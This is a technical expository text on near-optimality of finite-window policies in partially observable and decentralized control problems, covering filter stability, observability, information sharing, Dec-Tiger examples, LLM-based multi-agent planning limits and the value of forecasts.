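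### Filter stability

A filter is the rule that updates a belief after each action and observation. It is stable if two agents who start with different beliefs end up with nearly the same belief after taking the same actions and receiving the same observations.

For example, take a hidden state that is either A or B. At each step it stays the same with probability 0.7 and switches with probability 0.3, and a sensor reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. One agent starts 99 per cent sure of A and another 99 per cent sure of B. Both then receive the readings A, B, A, B. The probabilities they give to A differ by 0.97 after the first reading, 0.34 after the second, 0.13 after the third and 0.05 after the fourth. Four steps later, an agent that began its window with the wrong belief will make much the same decisions as one that began with the right belief.

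The gap closed because the state keeps switching at random, which makes old knowledge out of date, and because both agents get the same new evidence from the readings. In the tiger problem, the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so only the evidence can close the gap, and six sounds were not enough to make the first four irrelevant.

It took some time to turn the idea that a stable filter justifies short windows into a usable bound. White and Scherer's 1994 loss bound required the gap to shrink along every possible sequence of observations. Yu and Bertsekas showed in 2008 that, under a condition on long-run average cost, some finite window comes as close to optimal as desired, but their proof does not give its length. Kara and Yüksel's *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) gave the first bound that relates the loss to the window length with an explicit rate. It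 applies only if the planner knows the model and the discount factor is small, below 1/(4z + 1), where z measures how strongly a small change in the current belief affects the next one. The limit rises to about 1/(2z + 1) if the filter is stable for every possible sequence of observations. If z is 1, the general limit is 0.2, and at that discount factor a reward ten steps away is worth about a ten-millionth of an immediate one.

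Their 2021 paper removed both restrictions. It uses Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, and treats the window as the state. The agent explores by choosing actions at random, and its estimates converge to the solution of a superstate MDP. The fixed distribution in that MDP is the long-run distribution of the hidden state during exploration, which the agent never has to compute. The loss is at most 4C·a^(m−1)/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest absolute cost of a single step and a is a number that depends on the transitions and the sensor. If a is below 1, the bound shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

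This bound holds on average over what the agent might observe. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) added a guarantee for every sequence of observations, provided the transitions mix the states strongly enough. It also proved a version that measures the gap between beliefs using the distance between states. This suits continuous quantities such as position, where confusing two nearby points does little harm.

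### The truncation bound

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) state the conditions in the simplest form. Every state must be reachable from every other in one step with probability at least α, whatever the action, and every observation must have probability at least β in every state. After any update, each of the S states then has probability at least αβ. A share r = Sαβ of the new belief is therefore spread evenly over the states whatever the agent believed before. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss from truncating the history to a window of length m is at most

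4(1 − r)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)²

The two-state example above has α = β = 0.3, so r = 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 400 × 0.82^(m−1). Total rewards lie between −10 and 10, so no policy can lose more than 20 and a bound above 20 is useless. The bound first falls below 20 at m = 17 and below 1 at m = 32. With two actions, there are about 9 × 10¹⁸ windows of length 32.

Much of this length comes from the way Jordan and Kamgarpour estimate the rate. Kara and Yüksel calculate the rate as a = (1 − transition overlap) × (2 − sensor overlap), where the overlap of two probability distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. In the example, the next-state distributions from A and from B are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), which overlap by 0.6. The two distributions of readings also overlap by 0.6, so a = 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56.

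With only two states, one can also find a rate directly. The random switching shrinks any gap between beliefs to 0.4 of its size, and Bayes' rule can then widen it by a factor of at most 1.19, so each step leaves at most 0.48 of the gap. All three rates fit the same formula.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Bound below 20 from | Bound below 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Kamgarpour: minimum probabilities | 0.82 | m = 17 | m = 32 |
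| Kara and Yüksel: overlaps | 0.56 | m = 7 | m = 12 |
| Direct calculation for two states | 0.48 | m = 6 | m = 10 |

Even the direct calculation can greatly overstate the window an agent needs, because none of these bounds takes account of the agent's task. Suppose the agent earns 1 for naming the current state and −1 for naming the wrong one, and its guesses do not affect the state. Even after an endless run of A readings, it gives A a probability of only 0.62 before the next reading. If that reading is B, the probability of B rises to 0.59. The best guess is therefore always the latest reading, so an agent with m = 1 loses no reward.

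Kara and Yüksel saw the same in simulations of a machine that can break down, with a sensor that sometimes misreports its condition and an operator who decides when to pay for a repair. In two of the three versions they simulated, a was above 1, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the loss still fell as the window grew. They used the best result among the windows they tried as their estimate of the optimal cost, so they may have understated the losses.

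Jordan and Kamgarpour tested their method on a small problem called Probe. A hidden state switches 5 per cent of the time, one action measures the state, and two others bet on it. A good policy measures once, bets on the result for as long as the measurement stays in the window, then measures again. A longer window means fewer measurements, and the achievable value rose as m increased from 1 to 5. Here r is 0.0025, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the bound becomes useful only at a window of about 1,200. They calculated these values inside the superstate MDP, so the experiment shows how well the method estimates that model but does not measure the loss from truncation.

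They define filter stability as the gap between two beliefs shrinking at every step, whatever the observation, and incorrectly state that the two minimum probabilities guarantee this. Suppose the state stays put 99 per cent of the time and the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time. If two agents give state A probabilities of 0 and 0.01, then after one reading of A they will give it 0.50 and 0.67, so the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.17. Over a whole window, though, a standard argument shows that the gap is at most (1 − α)^(m−1). The truncation bound therefore still holds if there are at least as many possible observations as states, as in the worked example.

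### The data a longer window needs

An agent that does not know the model has to estimate the superstate MDP from experience. Jordan and Kamgarpour have it act at random for one long run and count how often each window leads to each other window. The agent needs enough examples of even the rarest window of length m followed by a given action, which may occur with a probability of only (β/A)ᵐ. Their guarantee requires a run whose length grows roughly as (A/β)^(2m). With two actions (A = 2) and β = 0.3, each extra step in the window multiplies the required run length by about 44.

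For m = 32 in the worked example, the theorem guarantees a total loss of at most 2.1, with 95 per cent confidence, only after a run of about 10⁶⁵ steps. Truncation accounts for 0.85 of that loss and estimation error for the rest. A shorter window needs far less data but increases the truncation loss. With the best m for each target loss, halving the target multiplies the data required by more than two million.

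For a fixed window, the amount of data the method needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the agent will tolerate in its estimates of the model. This is the same dependence as in an ordinary MDP, whereas earlier analyses of windowed learning gave 1/ε⁴. The main difficulty is the number of windows, since the requirement that every window be well estimated pushes the figure up to 10⁶⁵. Kara and Yüksel (2020) suggest that a planner could leave out windows that hardly ever occur, since they barely affect the average loss.

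### Observability

All the explicit rates so far depend on the state moving at random, but in many systems it does not. A fault in a machine may persist until someone repairs it, and a designer usually has more control over the sensors than over the machine. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, therefore make no assumptions about the transitions, only about the sensor.

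They take two distributions over states, p and q, and compare the distributions of observations, Kp and Kq, that each would produce. The sensor is observable with constant c if

‖Kp − Kq‖₁ ≥ c · ‖p − q‖₁ for every p and q

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. A sensor that reads one of two states correctly with probability 0.85 has c = 0.7, one that is right 70 per cent of the time has c = 0.4, and a coin flip has c = 0.

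Filter stability then follows from the observations alone. Suppose one agent has the correct belief and another has a wrong one. Observability ensures that they predict noticeably different readings. The actual reading comes from the distribution that the first agent predicted, so on average Bayes' rule moves the wrong belief towards the correct one. State transitions cannot undo this, because applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions never moves them further apart.

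The wrong belief therefore becomes accurate after a number of steps of order c⁻⁴·log(SH/ε), where H is the horizon and ε the permitted loss. A planner that uses windows of this length takes time H·(AO)^(O(c⁻⁴ log(SH/ε))), which is roughly the number of steps times the number of windows. For a fixed c this is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size K = 1,000, the polynomial K³ is 10⁹, the quasi-polynomial K^(log₂ K) is about 10³⁰ and the exponential 2ᴷ is about 10³⁰¹. The policy is also much shorter to write down than the optimal one, which can take exponential space. However, the window in the guarantee grows quickly as c falls, and becomes about nine times as long when an 85 per cent sensor is replaced by a 70 per cent one.

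Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Golowich and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches the algorithm. They constructed observable POMDPs with a fixed c for which no algorithm can get within 0.1 of the optimal value in time K^(o(log K)), where K is the largest of S, A, O and H. Aaronson mentions a claimed refutation of the hypothesis, and if it is correct, the bound needs a different justification.

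Observability is a demanding condition that fails whenever there are fewer possible observations than states, because two different distributions over states then produce the same distribution over observations. It also fails in the single-agent tiger problem, where the sound after opening a door carries no information, though this does no harm because the tiger has just moved to a random door. Dobson, Jog and Shiu prove in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (November 2026) that computing the best c for a given sensor is NP-hard. They construct, from any network, a sensor whose constant determines how easily the network can be cut into two parts, which is known to be NP-hard to compute.

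### Decodability

Dobson and colleagues propose a weaker condition that is easier to check. A sensor is decodable with constant d if some rule, possibly randomised, guesses the state from a single observation and is right with probability at least d, whatever the state. Linear programming finds the largest such d in polynomial time. Every observable sensor is also decodable, with d at least c²/9.

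Random guessing among S states gives d = 1/S, so every two-state problem is decodable with d = 0.5, even if the agent observes nothing. The condition excludes problems only when the number of states is large. The running time is exponential in 1/d, so a problem where random guessing is the best decoder takes time exponential in S.

Their planner works as follows.

1. After each observation, the planner draws a guess from the decoder and records it.
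2. It treats some steps as "reveals", at which the recorded guess is certain to be right. Each step is a reveal with probability d/2, independently of the others, but the planner never learns which steps were reveals.
3. For each of the last L steps, it works out what the current belief would be if the latest reveal had happened then. This needs only the actions, observations and guesses since that step.
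4. It keeps a probability for each of these possibilities. The current belief is the average of the L beliefs, weighted by these probabilities.
5. After the next step it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and rounds them, so that only finitely many combinations are possible.

With L = (2/d)·ln(4H²/ε), runs of L steps without a reveal are so unlikely that they account for at most a quarter of the permitted loss ε. The planner's state is a window plus a short list of probabilities, and dynamic programming over these states gives a near-optimal policy. Older observations can still affect decisions through the probabilities, so the proof does not need filter stability. The algorithm is of theoretical interest only, because even small problems have too many planner states. With two states, two observations, three actions, d = 0.85, a horizon of 100 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted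 loss of 1, L is 25 and there are about 10²⁷ different records of that length, before counting the probabilities.

Dobson and colleagues also construct a problem in which beliefs converge too slowly for a short window to suffice. The problem has two groups of n states, and at every step the state moves to a random member of its own group. Half the time, the agent observes a pair of states, one from each group, and knows that the current state is one of the two. This gives no information about the group. The other half of the time, it observes a plus or a minus, and the probability of a plus is 1/2 + 1/(4√n) in one group and 1/2 − 1/(4√n) in the other. An agent that starts with no information about the group needs a number of observations proportional to n to identify it.

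A pair observation lets the agent guess the state correctly half the time, so d is about 1/4 however large n is. The sensor also satisfies a variant of observability that measures distances by sums of squares, again with a constant that does not depend on n. The sensor therefore shows that this variant does not guarantee fast convergence. Under the original definition, c is at most 1/(4√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

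The example has only one action, so no policy can lose anything in it, but policies would differ if it ended with a bet on the group. With n = 10,000, an agent that has used a million observations would bet correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, while an agent with a window of 100 would be right about 51 per cent of the time. The decodable planner can keep its loss within 0.1 with an L of about 250, because its probabilities carry forward the evidence from plus and minus signs seen long before the window began.

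### What sensor noise does

Jordan and Kamgarpour identify noisy observations as a source of filter stability, while Kara and Yüksel, and Golowich and colleagues, identify informative ones. Both are right, because a disagreement between beliefs can shrink in different ways. A noisy reading changes a belief only slightly, so it cannot magnify a small disagreement as the surprising reading from the 99 per cent sensor did. If the state also moves at random, the disagreement fades by itself. An informative reading can magnify a disagreement when it is surprising, but on average it corrects whichever belief is wrong.

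Jordan and Kamgarpour's r is largest when the sensor is useless and zero when it is perfect, so the bounds are better for noisier sensors. This is odd, because a perfect sensor reveals the state, and a window of one observation is then enough. The better bounds do not mean better performance, because they measure the loss relative to the best full-history policy, which also gets worse with noise.

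The guessing game shows this more clearly if the state changes slowly. Suppose it stays the same with probability 0.95, with the same rewards of 1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the expected total rewards, counted from when the window is full, for an agent that follows the latest reading and one that follows the majority of the last three.

| Sensor accuracy | Latest reading | Majority of last three | 1 − r (lower gives a better truncation bound) | Observability constant c |
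|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 5.1 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.0 |

The truncation bound improves steadily down the table while the rewards fall to zero. Kara and Yüksel's a is below 1 here only if the sensor is less than 56 per cent accurate, so their bound applies only to sensors hardly better than guessing. The observability guarantee is instead stronger towards the top of the table.

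The extra readings help most when the sensor is moderately accurate. If the sensor is perfect, older readings only mislead the agent, and if it is useless, they carry no information. At 70 per cent accuracy, an agent using a window of three readings earns at least a quarter more reward than one using a window of one.

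## Guarantees when agents hold different information

An agent that infers the state almost perfectly from its observation window can still be very uncertain about its partners, whose actions it also has to predict.

Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened twice and agent 1 has heard "left" both times. With a hearing accuracy of 0.85, agent 1 is 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left. Agent 2 has heard "left" twice with probability 0.7225 if the tiger is there, and with probability 0.0225 if it is not. The probability that agent 2 has also heard "left" twice is therefore only 0.97 × 0.7225 + 0.03 × 0.0225, or about 0.70.

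| What agent 2 heard | Probability, given that agent 1 heard "left" twice | What agent 2 does under the best three-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.70 | Opens the right door |
| One of each | 0.26 | Listens |
| Right twice | 0.04 | Opens the left door |

If agent 1 opens the right door, its expected reward is 11.1, compared with 17.9 if it could be certain that agent 2 would open the same door. More listening does not remove its doubt about agent 2. After a third "left", agent 1 is 99.5 per cent sure that the tiger is behind the left door but only 61 per cent sure that agent 2 has heard the same three sounds. The planner has to choose rules that work well together even when the agents' histories differ.

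The tiling examination is a more extreme case. A single controller who saw both candidates' observations would need a window of only one step, but each separated candidate must remember an entire address.

### The coordinator

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a five-step method by which a team can recover a common belief if its members share part of their histories.

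1. Divide what each agent knows into common information, which sits in a shared memory that everyone can read, and private information, which only that agent has.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees the common information and nothing else. At each step the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a table that lists an action for each possible value of that agent's private information.
3. Each agent looks up its private information in its table and takes the action it finds there.
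4. The agents add some of their private data to the shared memory, under a protocol fixed in advance. The coordinator uses the new data to update a belief over the state and everyone's private information.
5. Solve the coordinator's problem. It is a POMDP in which the actions are prescriptions and the observations are the newly shared data.

No separate coordinator is needed, because its belief depends only on the common information and the prescriptions so far. Every agent can compute that belief and work out the same prescriptions on its own.

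Nayyar and colleagues use a one-step problem to show how the coordinator reduces the search. Two controllers each see a shared bit and a private bit, and each chooses one of two actions. Each controller has four possible inputs and so 2⁴ = 16 strategies, which gives 256 strategy pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value there are four prescriptions per controller, or 16 pairs, so 32 comparisons are enough.

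The method covers many kinds of information sharing. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), an overview of the field, lists earlier variants for periodic sharing and for agents that share their beliefs. In delayed sharing, each agent learns all of the others' observations and actions s steps late.

Sharing observations helps in the three-step Dec-Tiger problem even with a one-step delay. When the agents choose their last action, each knows both sounds from the first round but only its own from the second. If the two first-round sounds agree, the best prescription is for both agents to open the door opposite the sound, whatever they heard in the second round, because an agent that acted on its second sound would risk choosing a different action from its partner. If the first-round sounds differ, both listen again.

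| What the agents share | Best expected total over three steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.19 |
| Everything, one step late | 8.82 |
| Everything, at once | 13.02 |

The computation needed for planning grows rapidly with the delay. With a delay of s steps, an agent in Dec-Tiger could have heard any of 2ˢ private sequences of sounds, so it has 3^(2ˢ) possible prescriptions at each step. That is 9 for a delay of one step, 6,561 for three and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for five. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator receives no information and must choose complete policies in advance, which is the original problem.

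### Windows of shared data

Even with a short delay, the common information grows at every step, and the coordinator's POMDP can be as hard as any other. Liu and Zhang (2023) asked in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* when a window of common information is enough. Their results are for POSGs, so they cover agents with separate rewards as well as teams.

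They first proved that two conditions are necessary: the agents must share information, and their combined observations must satisfy observability. If either condition is missing, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, both for teams and for two-player zero-sum games. A team that shares everything but has uninformative sensors faces an unrestricted POMDP. If the team's combined observations are informative but the agents share nothing, any hard POMDP can be turned into an equally hard team problem by adding an idle partner who sees the state, as Bernstein and colleagues did for infinite horizons.

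Liu and Zhang also assume that the coordinator's belief does not depend on the policies the agents have been following. This can fail if, for example, the agents in Dec-Tiger share their sounds but not their actions. An old "left" is no longer evidence of where the tiger is once someone has opened a door, and the probability that someone has done so depends on the agents' policies. Under one-step delayed sharing, past actions are also common information, so this problem does not arise.

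For these games, planning time is proportional to the number of possible common histories times a polynomial in the number of possible private histories. If the agents forget nothing, the number of common histories times the number of private histories at step h is at least (OA)^(h−1), where O and A are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. Dec-Tiger has four joint observations and nine joint actions, so at step 10 this product is at least 36⁹, or about 10¹⁴.

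Liu and Zhang therefore shorten the common information and keep the private information whole. If H is the horizon, the resulting policy is within

2H·ε_r + H²·ε_z + H·ε_e

of an equilibrium. Here ε_r is the average error in predicting rewards from the shortened information, ε_z is the average error in predicting what the agents will share next, and ε_e is the tolerance in the equilibrium calculation at each step. Errors in predicting the shared data matter most in long problems. Over 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an ε_z of 0.0001 can cost one unit of reward out of a possible 100. Because these are averages, a window may do badly on histories that hardly ever occur.

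Given observability, a window of recent common information keeps these errors small, and Liu and Zhang prove that planning takes quasi-polynomial time for the five sharing patterns below. Agents that do not know the model can learn an equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time and with quasi-polynomial data. The last column lists what else the planner needs to find the best joint policy for a team.

| Sharing pattern | What stays private | Extra condition for the team optimum |
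|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares everything at once | Nothing | None |
| Everyone shares everything one step late | Each agent's latest observation | States, observations and rewards all separate by agent |
| Agent 1 shares its observations at once and agent 2 one step late; past actions are common | Agent 2's latest observation | None |
| Agent 1 alone controls the state and shares at once; agent 2 shares d steps late | Agent 2's last d observations | The reward is a sum of one term per agent |
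| No agent affects the state; everyone shares observations d steps late | Each agent's last d observations | The reward is a sum of one term per agent |

The delay d must be constant or grow no faster than the logarithm of the horizon. The guarantee also applies to agents that act on a window of shared data together with their private data. It does not cover the usual observation windows, which hold only an agent's own data.

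### Equilibrium and team optimum

Teams want the best joint policy, but an equilibrium may be much worse. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents act once and receive the same reward.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −10 | 6 |

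The team does best when both agents play b. But "both play a" is also a Nash equilibrium, because the reward would fall from 2 to −10 if one agent switched alone. A planner that improves one agent's policy at a time can get stuck there. If both agents start by playing a with probability 0.9, agent 1's expected reward is 0.8 for a and −8.4 for b, so agent 1 switches to always playing a, and agent 2 then does the same.

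The coordinator makes this choice at every step, with prescriptions in place of a and b. The team's value is linear in each agent's prescription when the others are fixed, so it is easy to improve one prescription at a time. But the value is not concave in all the prescriptions together, so the planner may have to compare many local maxima. Liu and Zhang proved that finding the global maximum is NP-hard even for two agents. Finding an equilibrium is easier because any local maximum is enough.

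The conditions in the last column of the table remove this difficulty. If one agent knows everything the other knows, the planner can optimise their actions in sequence. If the reward is a sum of one term per agent and at most one agent affects the state, each agent can optimise its own part. These restrictions are strong. For example, a reward that is a sum of separate terms cannot include a bonus for agreeing, which is central to Dec-Tiger. The condition for one-step delayed sharing also separates the states and observations, so the agents' problems are nearly independent.

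Liu and Zhang find approximate Nash equilibria for teams and for two-player zero-sum games. In other games they find correlated equilibria, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal.

### Learning without sharing

Another limitation of the sharing results is that the time and data required grow exponentially with the number of agents, because the numbers of joint actions and joint observations do. With ten agents that each have two actions and two observations, there are about a million joint action–observation pairs.

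Jordan and Kamgarpour avoid both sharing and this growth by letting agents interact only through their rewards, as when several transmitters compete for one radio channel. Each agent has its own state, which it observes imperfectly and which the other agents can neither observe nor affect. The game must also be a potential game, meaning that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its state or action. Teams with a shared reward always meet this condition.

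Decoupling removes the uncertainty agent 1 faced in Dec-Tiger, where both agents listen to the same tiger, so what one hears is evidence about what the other has heard. In a decoupled game, an agent's observations carry no information about its partners' states. The agent must still allow for what its partners are likely to do, but its old observations would not help it predict that. A window therefore has to summarise only the agent's own state, as in the single-agent problem.

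Jordan and Kamgarpour replace each agent's history with its last m steps and show that an approximate equilibrium of the resulting game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original. Each agent then learns from its own actions, observations and rewards, without communicating. Under filter stability, learning takes quasi-polynomial time and data, and neither grows exponentially with the number of agents. With m = 5, ten agents with two actions and two observations have 512 full windows each, or 5,120 in total, whereas a method that uses joint windows must track 512¹⁰, about 10²⁷.

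The result partly answers Goldman and Zilberstein's open question about independent agents who cannot see their own states exactly. Such agents do not need their full histories for an approximate equilibrium if filter stability holds and they visit the relevant windows often enough while learning. In simulations of a shared radio channel and of robots on a grid, the learning algorithm converged, and longer windows brought it closer to an equilibrium of the original game. These results do not guarantee that a team finds its best equilibrium.

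Sinha and colleagues make no assumption about the dynamics, but their guarantees are weaker. Each agent has a small memory, called an agent state. At every step, the agent uses its current observation and memory to choose an action and update the memory. An observation window is a special case in which the memory always holds the latest data. A learned memory can use its states more efficiently. In Dec-Tiger, seven memory states can store a count of "left" sounds minus "right" sounds from −3 to 3, which includes evidence from any time since a door last opened. A window limited to eight states can store only the last three sounds.

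The algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. The team's value never falls, and the algorithm reaches a local optimum in time polynomial in the size of the model. To avoid poor local optima such as "both play a", the agents begin with a risk-seeking objective that gives extra weight to high rewards. In the small game, an agent that maximises the average of eˣ, where x is the reward, rates a at 6.7 and b at 40.3 from the same starting point, so it moves to b. The algorithm then phases out this preference until the agents maximise ordinary expected reward. It also changes policies gradually, because committing early to one action leaves parts of the problem unvisited.

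On several standard Dec-POMDPs the algorithm did about as well as the best existing methods, and larger memories gave higher rewards. There is still no bound on how far a local optimum may be from the best policy with the same memory.

### Communication that comes and goes

Many teams can communicate only some of the time. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models a team whose access to a shared blackboard varies by chance, with probabilities that may depend on the state and the agents' actions. An aircraft might lose contact when it enters an area with radio jamming, so the planner has to consider how a route affects later communication. Agents act on their pooled histories while in contact and on their individual histories otherwise.

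This model includes the Dec-POMDP as the case in which contact never happens, and Al-Husseini and colleagues classify it as NEXP-complete too. They also prove it equivalent to a model of constant communication, which is a POMDP. The two results are consistent because their conversion adds entire histories to the set of observations, so the resulting POMDP can be exponentially larger.

They then computed optimal policies for several small problems.

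| Problem and number of steps | Never in contact | Sometimes in contact | Always in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Fire fighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Medical evacuation at sea, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the evacuation problem, where aircraft and boats carry patients to hospital, occasional contact closes 92 per cent of the gap between no contact and constant contact. In Dec-Tiger it closes 43 per cent, and in fire fighting even constant contact helps very little. Occasional contact can also make planning faster, although the worst case is no easier. It cut planning time for the ten-step Dec-Tiger problem from 271 seconds to less than one, but raised it from 4 seconds to 143 for a problem with two Mars rovers.

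Agents may also be able to choose what to send. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study teams that must learn both what to share and how to act, where each message reduces the team's reward. They show that the problem is intractable in general and look for tractable cases among "quasi-classical" teams. In such a team, whenever agent 1's action can affect what agent 2 later observes, agent 2 also knows by then what agent 1 knew when it acted. Dec-Tiger without sharing is not quasi-classical, because agent 1 can move the tiger by opening a door and agent 2 never learns what agent 1 had heard. Teams with one-step delayed sharing are quasi-classical. Liu and colleagues give quasi-polynomial algorithms for several examples of such teams, provided that the extra messages keep the team quasi-classical.

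Another approach is to communicate only when the agents' private data could change the decision. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives an example with two agents looking for fires. Each has found no fire in its own cell but has not told the other. Each is therefore most uncertain about its partner's cell, and both choose to swap places. They agree, but the plan is poor, because with pooled data they would know that both cells are probably clear and would check a third.

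In this method, each agent lists the data its partner might hold and works out the best joint action for each case. It then adds up the probabilities of the cases in which each action is best. If the most likely action has a probability of at least 1 − ε, the agent chooses it, and otherwise it asks to communicate.

In Dec-Tiger, with one decision left, an agent that has heard "left" twice calculates a 0.956 probability that the best joint action is for both agents to open the right door. This is the best action unless its partner has heard "right" twice. For an agent that has heard one of each, no joint action has more than a 0.37 probability of being best. With ε = 0.05, at least one agent asks to communicate in 44 per cent of runs, and the expected reward from the last step is 13.8, compared with 9.2 if the agents never communicate and 17.0 if they always do. The shortfall from 17.0 comes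 entirely from the 3 per cent of runs in which one agent hears "left" twice and the other hears "right" twice, so they confidently open different doors. Shimron and Indelman therefore also have each agent simulate its partner's choice to find the probability that the two will agree.

The method outperformed earlier ones in simulation. However, the agents plan fixed action sequences that don't respond to later observations, and the guarantee is relative to the best such sequence under full information sharing. The number of possible partner histories also grows exponentially with the time since the agents last communicated.

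### Delegation among language models

Some developers now divide a planning task among several language models, for example one that plans, others that carry out steps and another that reviews the result. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) treat such a system as a network whose members pass messages forward until the last one acts. They prove that if all the models work from the same evidence, such as one prompt and one set of documents, the network cannot do better on average than a single ideal decision-maker with that evidence. This is because whatever reaches the last model is a function of the evidence, perhaps with random noise added, so the ideal decision-maker could produce the same messages itself and act on them.

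They also calculate how much a lossy message worsens the final output. If that output is a probability forecast scored by its squared error, the expected loss equals the average squared difference between the beliefs before and after the message. Suppose one model hears two tiger sounds and passes on only the later one. The expected squared error rises from 0.086 to 0.128, and the increase of 0.042 equals the average squared difference between the two beliefs.

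The theorem is about information, and real language models are not ideal decision-makers, so a reviewer may still catch mistakes by using more computation on the same evidence. The limit also changes if a stage brings in its own evidence, such as a database record or a test result. The network can then beat a decision-maker who sees only the shared evidence, but not one who sees everything. Dec-Tiger is an example, because what the second agent hears is new evidence.

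When agents hold private evidence, the choice of what to report can matter a great deal. Ao and colleagues consider an inspector who learns which of k machines are free and which of 2ᵏ places holds the only spare, and who can send k bits to a coordinator. Each machine is more likely to be requested than the spare. With ten machines, the report that immediately answers the most requests uses all ten bits to show which machines are free, but a request for the spare may then take 1,023 checks. If the inspector reports the location of the spare instead, no request takes more than one check.

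## Theory of acting on forecasts

An observation window can also hold forecasts for the next K steps. A forecast helps an agent only if it contains information the agent does not already have, which depends on where the forecast comes from.

### Forecasts from the agent's own history

Suppose a battery controller runs a prediction program on its own record of electricity prices. The program's estimate of tomorrow's price is a function of data the controller already has, so it adds no information about the market. Signal B is a "garbling" of signal A if someone could produce B from A alone, perhaps by adding random noise, so the estimate is a garbling of the price record. Under the statistician David Blackwell's theorem, as *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) states it, a single decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B in every decision problem if and only if B is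 a garbling of A.

The program may still save computation, because planning directly from a long price record can take too long. Merlis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching*, calls this look-ahead planning and distinguishes it from look-ahead information, which is new knowledge about what will happen. Model predictive control, a standard engineering method, often involves only look-ahead planning. The controller simulates the system a few steps ahead, picks the best sequence of actions in the simulation, carries out the first action and repeats. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, point out that the simulated future may differ from the real one, because the controller's model is approximate.

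For an agent with a finite-window policy, however, a forecast computed from older data can add information. In the earlier tiger example, the agent has heard four rights and then two lefts, so a window of two sounds makes it almost certain that the tiger is on the left. If a program with the full history gives a probability of 0.17 that the next sound is also a left, the agent can calculate from this forecast that, given all six sounds, the tiger is on the left with probability only 0.03.

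An outside source, such as a weather service with satellites, can supply information that is not in the agent's history. The rest of this theory concerns forecasts from such sources.

### Forecasts of the weather and of other agents

A battery does not affect the wind, so a wind forecast holds whatever the agent does, and K numbers are enough to describe the next K steps. If the agent's actions do affect the forecast quantity, the forecast has to cover every action. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) uses a wind-farm model with 21 battery levels, 100 combinations of price and wind conditions, and nine actions. A table of the next state for every state and action, three steps ahead, would have 56,700 entries. Because the battery's charge follows directly from the action, three forecasts of price and wind are enough.

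Another agent's action may respond to what the first agent does, so it is not exogenous. Agent 1 can forecast agent 2's action from its own observations and agent 2's policy, as in Dec-Tiger, but this forecast adds no new information. Agent 1 gains new information from a message sent by agent 2 or by someone who can observe agent 2.

A forecast based on agent 2's past behaviour may also be wrong if agent 2 is still learning, or if it changes its plan after finding out what agent 1 intends.

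### What a forecast is worth

An agent has one unit of stored energy. It can sell now for 2, or wait and sell later for 1 or 4 with equal probability. Waiting without a forecast earns 2.5 on average. With a perfect forecast of the later price, the agent earns 3 on average, because it sells now if the price will be 1 and waits if it will be 4.

Now suppose the forecast is right with probability q, whichever price is coming. After a forecast of 4, waiting earns 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q on average. After a forecast of 1, waiting earns 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. The two forecasts are equally likely, so an agent that waits after a 4 and sells after a 1 earns

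½(1 + 3q) + ½ · 2 = 1.5 + 1.5q

| Accuracy q | Always follows the forecast | Makes the best use of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.9 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When q = 0.5, the forecast is no better than a coin flip. An agent that trusts it earns less than one with no forecast, because half the time the agent sells for 2 when waiting would earn 2.5 on average.

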